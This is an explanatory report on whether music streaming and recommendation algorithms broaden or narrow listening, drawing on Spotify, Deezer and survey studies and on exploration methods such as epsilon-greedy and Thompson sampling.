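| Effect on weekly listening | First two weeks | Weeks 2 to 24 | Week 25 onwards |
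|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different songs | +49% | +30% | +31% |
| Different genres | +43% | +23% | +22% |

The initial burst wore off, but six months after taking up Spotify, people were still listening to more music, and to a wider range of it, than before. Their plays on iTunes had fallen by 28% by then, so Spotify had partly replaced their old listening.

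Some of the extra breadth comes from extra listening, but people also spread their plays more evenly across artists. Datta and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each artist's share of a person's weekly plays. The index fell from about 0.20 before Spotify to about 0.165 in the long run, roughly the change from five equally played artists to six. For someone who plays 150 songs a week, a few dozen more plays alone would hardly change the index.

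People who took up Spotify also found more new music. Before they joined, about 15% of the artists they played each week were new to them. That share rose by 14 percentage points in the first two weeks and was still 3 points higher after six months. They played a smaller proportion of new artists a second time than before, but they played their best new songs more relative to their overall favourites.

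People who take up streaming may do so because they are about to explore more music anyway. Matching can't rule this out, since a sudden wish to explore doesn't show up in earlier listening. Datta and colleagues also compared people who joined Spotify early with people who joined later, so that everyone in the comparison wanted the service at some point. The effects on artists and songs were almost the same as in the comparison with non-joiners. A stable difference between joiners and non-joiners is therefore an unlikely explanation, although people may still have joined when they did because of a new interest in music.

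The participants weren't typical listeners. Their average age was under 25, about three-quarters were male, and all of them had joined a service that tracks their listening in order to recommend music. So the people who didn't take up Spotify also had access to algorithmic recommendations.

Spotify's recommendations were less developed at the time. Discover Weekly appeared on 20 July 2015, less than two weeks before the data end. The results held when the researchers left out the final weeks, after Spotify had improved its recommendations. The study is therefore good evidence about what happened when these listeners gained access to a huge catalogue, but weaker evidence about the heavily personalised service Marta uses. Datta and colleagues say they can't isolate the mechanism, though they think the lower price of variety had a strong influence.

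### How a larger catalogue can outweigh narrow recommendations

Stanford GSB's *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes* explains that people who buy music pay for each new thing they try, while subscribers can try more at no extra charge. Suppose a gamelan album costs €10, and Marta thinks there is a one in ten chance that she would love it. It would be worth €50 to her if she did and nothing otherwise. On average it is worth €5 to her, so she doesn't buy it. On Spotify she can try it in a few minutes without paying extra.

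Someone who takes up streaming will probably dislike most of the new music she tries, but she may find an occasional favourite that she would never have paid to hear. This matches the data, in which people returned to fewer of their new artists but played their best new songs more. The increase in new artists was also larger among people who had concentrated their listening on a few artists before streaming. This suggests that the cost of trying music, and not just a preference for a narrow range, had limited what some of them heard.

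A recommender can reduce the variety that streaming adds without cancelling it. In a made-up example, Marta regularly plays four styles from her CD collection. With Spotify's catalogue and a search box, she would play eight, but the recommender keeps bringing her back to morna, so she plays six. A study of people who take up streaming would correctly find that it adds two styles, and an experiment that switched off her recommendations would also correctly find that they remove two.

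The argument works only for people who choose music from the catalogue themselves. If someone lets the app choose everything, a catalogue of a hundred million tracks can broaden their listening only through the recommender, so the benefit might depend mainly on how good the recommendations are. Comparing people's listening before and after they join Spotify can't separate the effects of the catalogue and the recommender, because people get both at the same time.

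### Broader listening and more similar listeners

Streaming might make each person's listening more varied while making different people's listening more alike. Knox, Datta and Bronnenberg (2017), in *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior*, pointed out that a platform can help people find music that suits their individual tastes but may also have reasons to promote the same music to everyone. Knox and Datta (2023), in *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity*, used listening records from several devices to examine whether adopting Spotify makes people's listening more alike. A Marketing Science Institute summary, *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, reports that listeners do appear to become more alike and to favour promoted artists, but that their listening expands overall and aggregate diversity stays about the same.

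A small example shows how these seemingly contradictory results can all be true. Four people each play a different artist, A, B, C or D. Then all four join a service that promotes artist E, and each gives half of their plays to E. Each person's entropy rises from 0 to 0.69. The four people are also more alike, because they now have an artist in common. The entropy of their combined plays is unchanged at 1.39, because E's large share offsets the addition of a fifth artist.

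MSI attributes the growing similarity to algorithms. But people who adopt Spotify also get editorial playlists, charts and a new catalogue, so comparing them with other people can't show that the algorithms are responsible.

### French streamers and non-streamers

Surveys cover people whom listening logs miss. *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) used a 2018 survey in France to compare people who streamed music, films or television series with people who didn't. The music sample had 1,953 streamers (average age 40) and 6,015 non-streamers (average age 54). The streamers were also much better educated.

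A raw comparison of streamers and non-streamers would mostly have reflected differences in age and education, so the researchers used matching, which means selecting or reweighting non-streamers so that they resemble the streamers. Coavoux and Aussant matched people on dozens of characteristics, including income, parents' education, how often they used the internet and how many genres of music they listened to at age 12. They also accounted for how varied people's tastes were in other areas, such as books and films, because someone who likes variety in everything might be more likely to subscribe.

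A preprint of *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* reports that streamers consumed more genres than matched non-streamers, by 0.2 genres for music, 0.6 for films and 1.2 for television series. In standard deviations, which measure how much people typically vary, these differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.46, so the effect on music is tiny. The difference in how many music genres people said they liked was not statistically significant in the main analysis, so streamers may have listened to slightly more genres without liking more.

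The survey counts the genres people say they listen to, which is a crude measure, and it can't separate the effect of recommendations from that of the catalogue. Still, it provides no evidence that people who stream listen to fewer genres than similar people who don't.

Coavoux and Aussant suggest that streaming affects people mainly by changing cultural markets, and less by changing how they experience culture. That could explain why the effect is larger for television than for music. Subscription services may have given French viewers many series they couldn't easily watch before, whereas radio, CDs and free websites already offered most genres of music.

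The researchers also find that streaming widens the gap in cultural variety between the working classes and the elite. Differences in who streams would be enough to widen it somewhat. In the music sample, nearly half of the people with graduate degrees streamed, compared with about one in eight of those who hadn't finished high school. If streaming added the same number of genres for everyone who used it, this difference in use would widen the gap between these two groups by less than a tenth of a genre for music and by more than a third of a genre for television series, where the effect of streaming is larger.

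## How much unfamiliar music listeners want, are offered and accept

Taking up streaming seems to broaden what people play, but a service can still recommend too little unfamiliar music. To test whether it does, researchers need to know how much unfamiliar music people say they want, how much the service offers them and how much of it they accept. If a service offers less than people want and would accept, it is too cautious. If it offers more than they accept, critics who call it too cautious have to argue that people would come to like music they now turn down.

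### What Deezer users say and what they play

Shakespeare and Roth combined Deezer users' survey answers with their listening records to compare how much new music users wanted, were offered and chose to play. (This is separate from their study of which recommended songs people go on to choose.) Users commonly said they wanted a balance of new and familiar music, but they chose to play less new music than the algorithm offered them.

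This is evidence against the idea that listeners are eager for unfamiliar music but the service doesn't offer it. Shakespeare and Roth relate it to research on search engines and social media, where users' own choices may be the main reason they see a narrower range of content. Most research on music relies on records of what people played, which don't show whether the service offered little new music or the listener skipped it.

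The result doesn't show that Deezer offers too much novelty, though. Suppose a playlist has 100 songs, half of them new to Marta, and she plays 45 of the familiar ones and 30 of the new ones. New songs make up 50% of what she was offered but only 40% of what she played. Yet she has played 30 new songs and may be delighted with them. Almost any service that recommends unfamiliar songs will see this pattern, because people reject them more often than old favourites.

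The service would be wrong to treat 40% as the share of new songs Marta wants. If it cut new songs to 40% of what it offers, she would still reject them more often than familiar ones, and they would make up 31% of her plays. If it then cut their share of offers to 31%, they would make up 23% of her plays, and after ten rounds less than 2%, even though her willingness to try a new song had not changed.

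People also differ in how much unfamiliar music they want. In *Familiarizing with Music*, 4,070 Deezer users rated how much they agreed that unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them and that they wanted to find out more. About 38% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest chose the middle of the scale. Recommending the same amount of unfamiliar music to all of them would probably give some too little and others too much.

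The researchers then checked whether users who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music explored more. They sorted songs into 128 clusters, using playlists to judge which songs belong together, and recorded which clusters each person played during six months. In the following week, people who disagreed most strongly with the statement played songs from about 7 clusters that were new to them, compared with about 8.5 for people who agreed, but not strongly. Across all users, the correlation between stated interest and new clusters was 0.06, so the survey answer barely predicts how much a particular person will explore in a given week.

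The method may understate the connection. The researchers ignored any song that a person played only once during the year, because they wanted to count music that people had got to know. Someone who played forty gamelan pieces once each would not be counted as having explored them. A single week is also a short period for measuring curiosity. Stated interest was a somewhat better guide to how varied people's listening was over six months, with a correlation of 0.19.

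### What the services offer

Whether a service offers enough unfamiliar music depends partly on what counts as unfamiliar. Shakespeare and colleagues conclude that algorithms may introduce users to more new music than they find for themselves, but from a narrower range. A techno fan, for example, could be offered many new songs but little besides techno. Listeners who complain that recommendations are too cautious could therefore be getting enough new songs, but ones too similar to what they already play.

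Some listeners want new music to be similar to what they know. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italian listeners for *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*. One said that algorithms were very useful for finding new bands similar to the three or four a person might be used to. This listener valued recommendations that a critic might call timid.

A small experiment gives a rough idea of how many Discover Weekly songs are new to listeners. In *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery*, Manolovitz and Ogihara (2020) asked 19 Spotify users to share their latest 30-song Discover Weekly playlist before hearing it. The users already knew only 26 of the 570 songs, or just under 5%. The sample sizes in the paper's statistical tests imply that, on first hearing, users liked about 51% of the songs, were neutral or unsure about 31%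 and disliked 18%.

Discover Weekly offered these listeners a lot of unfamiliar music, and they accepted about half of it straight away. But the playlist is designed for discovery, so the result doesn't show how often Spotify's radio stations or home page offer anything new. It also doesn't show how many of the 570 songs came from styles the listeners didn't already play.

### Has Spotify become more cautious?

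Knight's claim that Spotify's algorithm has become more conservative needs evidence of a change over time. His weariness with its recommendations shows that they can become tiresome, but not that Spotify changed its algorithm in 2024, 2025 or any other year.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement that would settle the question, such as the share of recommended songs that are new to the listener, calculated the same way each year for similar listeners. Malik and Morrow's study of Spotify playlists covers only February 2025, so it can't show a trend.

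Spotify's own statements reveal little about whether the amount of unfamiliar music it recommends has changed. It says it only recommends songs listeners will probably enjoy, without indicating any change in policy, and it gives only one figure for the exploration rate on its home page, which can't show a trend. Spotify has also kept spam and "slop" out of its recommendations, but probably few listeners wanted to discover those tracks.

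*The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest thing to trend data. It followed 100,000 paying American subscribers from 2016 to 2019 and counted a play as a discovery if it was the person's first play of that song in the data. Over the first two years, discoveries from chosen listening fell as a share of all plays, while discoveries from programmed listening held steady. This measure showed no sign of growing caution, but the data end five years before the alleged change.

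Listeners could also think an algorithm is growing more cautious when it hasn't changed. Suppose a service has 500 songs that suit Marta and plays her ten of them at random each night. On the first night, all ten are new to her. After 50 nights, she will already have heard about 64% of the songs it plays her, and after 100 nights about 87%. Real services keep adding new releases, so the effect should be weaker, but someone who has used Spotify for eight years has good reason to find it more repetitive than in their first year.

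### How interest changes with repeated listening

Listeners who turn down unfamiliar music might like it if they heard it more often. People tend to like something more after encountering it several times, until they get bored. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Knight's model rests on a similar assumption about whole styles of music.

In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) looked for the effect in Deezer's records. They chose the 124 songs on seven albums released on 19 November 2021, because few people would already know them. They followed 125,000 users who encountered at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. For each encounter, they recorded whether the person played the song for at least 30 seconds.

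The share of people who did so rose over the first few encounters, peaked and then slowly fell. The researchers fitted this curve to the data:

P(listen) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

Here x is the number of encounters so far, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The expression in brackets is largest when x = 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002), so interest peaks at 12 encounters.

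For 30 classic rock albums, including Nirvana's *Nevermind*, interest only declined, presumably because most listeners were already used to the songs. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same contrast between new albums and classic rock.

The rise for new albums was very small. According to the formula, the probability of listening rises from about 78.8% to a peak of 79.5%, then falls to about 75% by the fortieth encounter. The formula fits the data imperfectly, so the real rise may have been steeper, but these listeners were keen from the start. The data exclude people who gave up after three plays, and anyone who encounters a song 40 times in two months is probably a fan of the artist, as Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge.

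The study therefore shows how Adele's fans get used to a new Adele album, one of the seven, but not how Marta would take to gamelan. Four songs from Adele's album peaked after different numbers of plays, and Sguerra and colleagues suggest that the songs that peaked later were less like what her fans were used to. If so, a completely unfamiliar style might need far more than 12 hearings, but the data don't show this.

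Laboratory research mostly supports the rise and fall. Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies of music preference and found that 50 were compatible with the full curve or with part of it. Montoya and colleagues pooled 268 curves from 81 articles on all kinds of stimuli and found the same shape overall, but for sounds their fitted curve fell first and then rose. Sguerra and colleagues cite both results.

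### Playing people the same new songs again

A service has more control over repetition than a laboratory, because it can put a new song on next week's playlist as well. Manolovitz and Ogihara tried this with the 19 Discover Weekly playlists. Each person received ten songs a week for six weeks. Of the 30 different songs, ten appeared once, ten twice and ten three times. After each playlist, the listeners marked every song as liked, disliked, or neutral or unsure.

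Most of the songs that people heard more than once kept their first rating (263), while 73 went up and 43 went down. These counts understate how often ratings rose when they could, because people liked about half of the songs to begin with, and those ratings could only stay the same or fall.

The songs that people were neutral about at first are the most relevant to a cautious recommender, which might drop them after one play. Of the 116 such songs that were repeated, people liked 43 and disliked 20 by the end. Six weeks of repetition therefore added about two liked songs per listener, a modest gain for little effort. Some of the changes may be noise, since a person who is unsure about a song might give a different answer on another day.

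A month later, the researchers asked which songs people had gone back to on their own. People were more likely to return to songs they had heard two or three times than to songs they had heard once. The difference was clear for songs they had liked at first, but not for songs they had felt neutral about. According to Manolovitz and Ogihara's poster, people returned to fewer than 5% of the songs they disliked or felt neutral about.

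Repetition may therefore have helped mainly by reminding people of songs they already liked. By the end of the six weeks they had forgotten 19% of the songs altogether. The effect on memory may also be larger in the experiment than in everyday listening, because listeners had to sort each song by title and artist every time they heard it.

Repeats also lowered listeners' ratings of the playlists for discovery, from 3.88 out of 5 when every song was new to 3.12 when half were repeats and 2.41 when all were. Their enjoyment hardly changed. A service that repeats promising songs would probably seem more cautious to its users, even if it helped them develop new tastes.

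### Who explores, and when

Much of the variety in people's listening comes from rotating songs they already know. After 10,000 plays, the average subscriber studied by Mok and colleagues had played 2,668 different songs, so nearly three-quarters of the plays were repeats. Yet in an average week, more than half of plays were of songs the listener hadn't played the week before. Someone who asks for a balance of old and new may be thinking partly of songs they haven't heard for a while.

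Older subscribers discovered more songs than younger ones, though the difference nearly disappeared after age 35. The table also shows how long songs took to become favourites, which the researchers defined as a person's ten most-played songs over 28 days.

| Age | Different songs per 100 plays | Days from first play within which 90% of favourites got there | Christmas music as a share of December discoveries |
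|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 16 | 230 | 2.8% |
| 25–34 | 22 | 294 | 3.5% |
| 35–44 | 26 | 359 | 4.7% |
| 45–54 | 25 | 411 | 5.3% |
| 55–64 | 26 | 475 | 6.6% |

Mok and colleagues conclude that people explore more as they age. But their data start in 2016, so a record that a 60-year-old has owned since 1975 counts as a discovery the first time she streams it. The age gap appears only for music released before 2014, and discoveries of older music decline over the four years of data, as would happen if people were gradually looking up their old collections. Some discoveries also reflect other people's taste. Children's music made up 1% of discoveries among subscribers aged 35 to 44, at least twice the share in any other age group.

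People who discovered more songs didn't have much broader taste. The correlation between a person's discovery rate and the breadth of their listening was only 0.19, and older subscribers played a larger number of different songs but from a narrower range of music. Cautious recommendations would easily please someone who looks for new songs within a narrow range, while someone who is happy replaying a varied collection might not want recommendations at all.

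The same person also explores much more in some weeks than in others. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers shuffled the order of each person's songs. Only 12% of people had steadier weekly discovery rates in their real history than in the shuffled one. Weeks with many discoveries tended to follow one another. A service that measured Marta's interest in new music in a month when she discovered little would underestimate it for the rest of the year.

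Breaks in routine seem to set off some of these bursts. *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration* (Kim, Askin and Evans, 2024) used the records of 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. It placed songs in an embedding and measured how far each person's average position in a month was from their average over the previous six months. In months when people travelled farther from home, their listening also shifted more, usually towards what was popular at their destination.

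The comparison is between different months for the same person, so the result can't be explained by adventurous people both travelling more and exploring more. But a person might still plan a trip to Brazil because she has started listening to samba. The COVID-19 lockdowns help address this problem because listeners didn't choose them. South Africa imposed a strict national lockdown in March 2020, while Australia's restrictions were milder. South African users' listening then shifted more than Australian users', although the two groups had followed similar trends before. This comparison covers only two countries, with about a thousand users in each.

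The measure also picks up changes unrelated to novelty. If Marta gave up death metal for a month and played only the mornas she has known for decades, her average position would move a long way. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that the farther people travelled, up to a point, the more likely they were to keep listening afterwards to the music they had explored on the trip. This suggests that the changes were not only a matter of mood.

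When people try a new kind of music, they tend to start with its hits. In *Familiarizing with Music*, the first song people played from an unfamiliar cluster of songs scored about 26% higher for popularity than the cluster's average and was less typical of the cluster. Over the next nine songs, people moved towards less popular and more typical ones. A service that introduced Marta to metal with its most obscure and characteristic records would reverse the order people tend to choose for themselves.

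### Why people play less new music than they say they want

One explanation is that listeners prefer the familiar and like to think of themselves as more adventurous than they are. It is easy to say in a survey that unfamiliar styles are intriguing. In an experiment by Ward, Goodman and Irwin, which Manolovitz and Ogihara summarise, people rated how much they liked songs and then chose between a familiar one and an unfamiliar one. They tended to choose the familiar song regardless of their ratings. The experimenters concluded that people prefer familiar music even though they claim to want more novelty.

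But if people choose a familiar song over one they rated more highly, their choices don't simply show what they like. They may value familiarity for reasons the ratings don't measure, such as being able to sing along. Or they may choose the familiar song because it is safer, and enjoy it less than they would have enjoyed the other. Porcaro and Monaldi found that listeners often use music platforms out of routine, which is another reason not to treat every play as a considered preference.

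The other explanation is that people undervalue unfamiliar music when choosing what to play, because they judge it by how it sounds now rather than how it will sound after ten hearings. The Discover Weekly experiment supports this for some songs. People came to like 37% of the repeated songs they had at first felt neutral about, and a recommender that relied on their first reaction would have dropped all of them. But those songs came from playlists that Spotify had already matched to each listener's taste. There is much less evidence for styles far from a listener's taste, which Knight thinks people undervalue most.

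People's choices after recommendations stop are more informative than their first reaction. In Spotify's podcast experiment, the effects shrank quickly once the personalised suggestions ended, which suggests that people had followed them without acquiring much of a taste for what they heard. The travellers on Deezer kept some of the music they had explored, but it came with memories of a holiday, so a playlist might not have the same effect.

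People want different amounts of new music at different times, but both explanations assume that the survey answer and the listening records reflect one fixed preference. Marta might want mostly new music on holiday and none on a tired Tuesday evening. She could truthfully tell a survey that she wants a balance and still skip most of the unfamiliar songs the service plays her on Tuesdays. The service would need to offer her new music at better times, but might not need to offer more of it.

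Timing can't explain everything, because someone may never be in the mood for a style that sounds like noise to them. To find out whether such listeners are missing something, researchers would have to play an unfamiliar style to a randomly chosen group regularly for several months and then let them choose what to play. Some of them should keep playing the new style if they had been undervaluing it, but they should drop it if they prefer what they know.

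## How services can add exploration, and what it gains

As far as published work shows, streaming services haven't run that long experiment, but they and other companies have tried several ways of recommending items that their usual rankings would have left out. Most of these trials measured whether people played more, and very few measured whether their listening became broader.

### Exploring is different from varying a list

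A service can vary a playlist without exploring. If Marta has played morna, fado and metal for years, the service can mix all three and confidently predict that she will like every song. A playlist of thirty gamelan pieces is monotonous, but it is exploration if the service has no basis for predicting how she will react. Dingjan (2020) makes the same distinction in *Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems*.

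A service can use exploration to learn about a listener or about a song. If Marta, who listens to morna, hears gamelan for the first time, the service learns mostly about her. If she hears a morna by an unknown singer, it learns mostly about the singer. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these user exploration and item exploration in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. Item exploration helps new musicians find an audience, but Marta could get a great deal of it and still hear only morna.

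### Epsilon-greedy choice on Spotify's home page

A system that never explores can lose good recommendations by chance. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two items that users each click 10% of the time. If the service shows each item ten times, the two get the same number of clicks in only 31.3% of cases. In about 45% of cases, one gets at least one click and the other gets none. A system that only exploits would then stop showing the item with no clicks, and so never collect the data to show that it was just as good.

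The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. The service predicts how likely the user is to play each of n candidates. Most of the time it recommends the candidate with the highest prediction, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks one of the n at random. The random pick may happen to be the top candidate, so the probabilities are

P(top candidate) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(each other candidate) = ε/n.

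With 100 candidates and an ε of 5%, the service recommends the top candidate 95.05% of the time and each of the others 0.05% of the time.

McInerney and colleagues used epsilon-greedy in Bart, a system for choosing the shelves on Spotify's home page and the items on each shelf. According to *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, Spotify chose the method because it was simple to run and because engineers could easily calculate how likely the service had been to show each item. They need those probabilities to correct the service's records for its own past choices about what to show.

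Spotify explored only among the 100 items that seemed most relevant to the user, to limit bad recommendations. A "random" item for Marta would therefore still be close to what she already plays. McInerney and colleagues tested Bart on stored data and in a live A/B test, but they acknowledge that they hadn't designed the ranking to promote diversity. They also leave open whether the reward Bart maximised was a good measure of satisfaction.

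Spotify's newer home-page system, which balances music and podcasts, also uses epsilon-greedy choice. In an A/B test, Feijer and colleagues compared it with a version that based each user's target mix on their past 90 days of listening. With the new system, people streamed the podcasts they saw at a 36.6% higher rate, and everything on the page at a 3.9% higher rate. Total minutes streamed rose by 1.3%.

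These results don't isolate the effect of exploration, because the two versions also set the target mix differently. Nor do they measure musical breadth. A techno listener who starts playing a football podcast is using Spotify for more things, but hasn't broadened their taste in music. Deezer's *carousel bandits*, which choose the playlists to show in a row of cards, have a similarly short-term goal. A recommendation counts as a success if the user streams the playlist at least once.

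### Thompson sampling

Epsilon-greedy selection wastes plays because its random picks are as likely to be from a style a listener has skipped fifty times as from one they have never heard. Thompson sampling explores most where the service has the least data.

For each style, the service keeps a range of plausible values for the chance that Marta will play a song to the end. A convenient way to describe the range is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Here a is one plus the number of songs she has finished, and b is one plus the number she has skipped. To choose a song, the service does the following:

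1. It draws a random value from each style's distribution.
2. It plays a song from the style with the highest value.
3. It adds one to that style's a if Marta finishes the song, or one to its b if she skips it.

Suppose Marta has finished 80 mornas out of 100 and has never heard gamelan. Morna's distribution is Beta(81, 21), which is concentrated around 0.8. Gamelan's is Beta(1, 1), which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so its draw is higher than morna's about 21% of the time. If Marta finishes her first gamelan piece, that chance rises to 37%. If she skips it, the chance falls to 4%, then to 1% after a second skip and 0.2% after a third. As the distributions narrow, the draws stay closer to the averages and the service explores less.

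An epsilon-greedy service choosing between the same two styles, with an ε of 5%, would play gamelan 2.5% of the time however often she skipped it. That is inefficient if her taste is fixed. But if she needs several hearings before she can enjoy gamelan, Thompson sampling in this simple form will probably stop playing it too soon. The epsilon-greedy service will keep playing it occasionally, and these random plays are much like the random errors in Knight's model.

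Thompson sampling can also explore far too much at the start. If there were 20 styles that Marta had never heard, each starting at Beta(1, 1), the service would at first pick morna only about 1.5% of the time, even when she opened the app for Cape Verdean music. A service can avoid this by drawing a random value near its usual prediction for each item, with more spread where it has less data.

### Why thinly spread exploration can fail

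Suppose Marta hears 40 songs a day and the service uses 5% of them, or two a day, to explore. If it spreads them evenly over 20 unfamiliar styles, she hears each style once every ten days. A new style needed eight plays to overtake a familiar one in the earlier example, which would take 80 days here. A one-month A/B test would end after three plays of each style, when exploring had only made her listening worse.

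The service could instead use directed exploration, which concentrates the same two songs a day on a few promising styles. The table shows how much 60 exploratory plays in 30 days would raise or lower Marta's enjoyment, compared with 60 more plays of a familiar style. It uses the enjoyment figures from that earlier example and assumes that she would come to like every style.

| Styles explored | Plays of each style | Change in enjoyment |
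|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | −12.0 |
| 10 | 6 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 12 | +4.5 |
| 3 | 20 | +7.5 |

Her enjoyment for the whole month would be 720 units without exploration, so these effects range from a loss of 1.7% to a gain of 1.0%. The amount of exploration is the same in every row, but a company could conclude that its listeners don't want unfamiliar music if it tested the first version, or that they do if it tested the last.

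Directed exploration is riskier, though. If Marta never comes to like a style and her enjoyment stays at 0.3 per play, she loses 6 units over 20 plays, while a style she does come to like gains her only 2.5 within the month. Exploring three styles for the full 20 plays would therefore leave her better off by the end of the month only if she came to like about 70% of the styles the service picked.

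The service could reduce the risk by dropping a style early if her enjoyment of it isn't rising. Her average enjoyment would be a poor guide, because after three plays of a promising style it is still only 0.4, well below the 0.6 she gets from a familiar one. Real skips and plays are much noisier than these figures, so a rise would be hard to detect from one listener's first three plays. It might be easier if the service could also use the records of similar people who had already got to know the style.

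### What ordinary tests miss

The best evidence that standard A/B tests can undervalue exploration comes from Google's work on short videos, not from music. Su and colleagues report that such tests often find exploration has a neutral or even negative effect on engagement. One reason is that the benefits take time to appear. Another is that both groups of users normally share the same catalogue, so if exploration helps an obscure video find its audience, the system starts recommending it to the comparison group too. Both groups then benefit, but only the exploration group had to be shown the videos that failed.

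To prevent this, Su and colleagues split the videos as well as the users. For example, if 5% of users were in the exploring group, they could see only their own 5% of the catalogue. Letting them explore all of it would have spread their views across too many videos, much as in the example with 20 styles. The system reserved some places in this group's recommendations for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these places, and the researchers counted only the responses it received afterwards.

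With exploration, 119% more videos received over 100 positive responses within a week. Over three months, the numbers of videos passing 10,000, one million and ten million responses each rose by about half. So exploration found future hits as well as videos with a small following.

This still didn't show that viewers were better off. In a separate four-week experiment, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in one group. Fewer people had a satisfying session on a given day, as predicted by a model trained on surveys. The loss grew over time and was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden.

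Su and colleagues infer that people would be more satisfied if more videos had an audience. The inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as obscure ones. The researchers also note that the benefit might level off as the catalogue grows.

Most of this concerns item exploration. The system chose obscure videos for each person partly for their similarity to what that person had already watched. A music service that did the same would play Marta more songs by unknown morna singers. That would help the singers and perhaps Marta, but it wouldn't show whether she liked gamelan.

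The researchers then tested a form of Thompson sampling for six weeks, with 0.3% of users in each group. The usual system predicts how likely a user is to watch a video to the end. The new one replaced that prediction with a random draw around it, with more variation for new and less popular videos. The number of satisfied daily users rose steadily in this ordinary A/B test, so exploration doesn't always look bad in such tests.

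This test also measured breadth directly, which is rare. The number of different topics that each user responded to positively rose by 1.25%, or half a topic for someone who usually responds to 40. Some of the increase may reflect people watching more videos, since the researchers don't report adjusting for that. The effect is small, but it is the clearest sign in any of these large trials that exploration can broaden what people use.

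### Rewarding what lasts

A service may be able to make better long-term recommendations without any random choices, by predicting what people will return to. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that Spotify built for this purpose. It recommends only shows that the user has never played, and scores each one by

chance of trying it × (1 + expected number of later days of listening),

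where the later days are those in roughly the next two months. Suppose Marta has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show, but people like her usually return to it on only one day. Its score is 0.10 × 2, or 0.20. She has only a 6% chance of trying a history show, but people like her return to it on five days, so its score is 0.06 × 6, or 0.36. A system that maximised immediate plays would recommend the interviews, while this one recommends the history.

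In the first A/B test, users in 12 countries or regions each received one recommendation from a small set of Spotify's own shows, and the researchers tracked their listening for 60 days. All the methods tested picked the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, fewer people tried the long-term method's pick than the usual method's, but they spent 81% more minutes on it over the 60 days and listened to it on 32% more days. The median listener's time was higher by a similar proportion, so a few heavy listeners don't explain the result.

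The second test was closer to everyday use. For nine weeks, it changed the ranking on one home-page shelf, where tens of thousands of shows were eligible. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than with the usual ranking. Over the first six weeks, the number of users who made at least one lasting discovery was 5.4% higher. A lasting discovery was a new show that a user played on three or more days for at least two hours in total. The gains took weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated them.

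Maystre and colleagues trained their model on people who had found each show anywhere in the app, including by search. Its predictions were almost exactly right for people who found the show through a recommendation. A recommended podcast can therefore become as lasting a habit as one people find for themselves, unlike the algorithmic song discoveries in the Orange study.

The podcast recommender responds well to the complaint that services focus only on what people play tonight. It doesn't fully address under-exploration, because its score doesn't include the value of learning about the user. It picks the show with the highest expected long-term value based on existing records. The tests also didn't measure breadth, so Marta's lasting discovery could be her first history podcast or her fifth true-crime show.

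Music services could also train a separate model for discovery. They usually train one model to predict the next song a user will play, then remove the songs the user already knows from its list. Jindal, Di Benedetto and Stein (2026), of Amazon Music and Audible, point out in *Why One Size Doesn’t Fit All* that 60–70% of listening is to familiar music, so such a model mainly learns to predict repeats. They instead trained models only on the songs or artists that each person was playing for the first time.

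The test used the records of about 3.4 million Deezer users and about 916,000 users in the Yambda-5B dataset. A model's main score is higher when the user's actual next discoveries appear among its top 100 predictions, and higher still when they appear nearer the top. For new songs, the specialised models scored 195% higher than the general one on Deezer and 43% higher on Yambda-5B. For new artists on Yambda-5B, they scored 111% higher.

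The Deezer figure somewhat overstates the specialised model's advantage. It compares that model, which scored 0.293, with a general model that scored 0.099. An older, simpler method, also trained on all listening, scored 0.130, so the specialised model did a little more than twice as well. Specialising the older method made almost no difference, apparently because that method ignores the order in which people discover music.

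Jindal and colleagues also trained the discovery models only on artists that people went on to play at least five times. The gain for new artists rose from 111% to 159%. As with podcasts, focusing on discoveries that last seems to help, even when every discovery counts equally in the test.

These tests used stored data, so they show that the models predicted discoveries better, but not that anyone discovered more. Like other tests of this kind, they don't count a suggestion as correct if the user never came across the music. A discovery also only has to be a new song or artist, so a specialised model could become very good at finding Marta new songs within morna.

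### What unfamiliar songs cost in skips

Other researchers have changed the ranking itself to favour less obvious songs. Hansen (2021), in *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, presents a study with Spotify researchers that compared four ways of doing this, using data from 20 million listening sessions by a million users. The study scored each song for "diversity" in one of two ways, giving higher scores either to songs less like those the user had played before or to less popular songs.

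The simplest method adds a bonus to each song's relevance score in proportion to its diversity score. Interleaving takes some songs from a list ranked by relevance and some from a list ranked by diversity. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with an extra reward when it recommends a diverse song and the user plays it. The last method uses a submodular function to pick relevant songs whose diversity scores differ from each other, so the list contains both familiar and unfamiliar music.

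The table compares each method, at its strongest setting for unfamiliar songs, with a reinforcement-learning model trained only for relevance. The last column shows the change in the share of recommended songs that people played without skipping.

| Method | Similarity to the user's past music | Songs played without skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward | −10.8% | −1.1% |
| Bonus | −16.8% | −2.9% |
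| Interleaving | −12.7% | −4.5% |
| Mixed scores | −3.5% | −0.7% |

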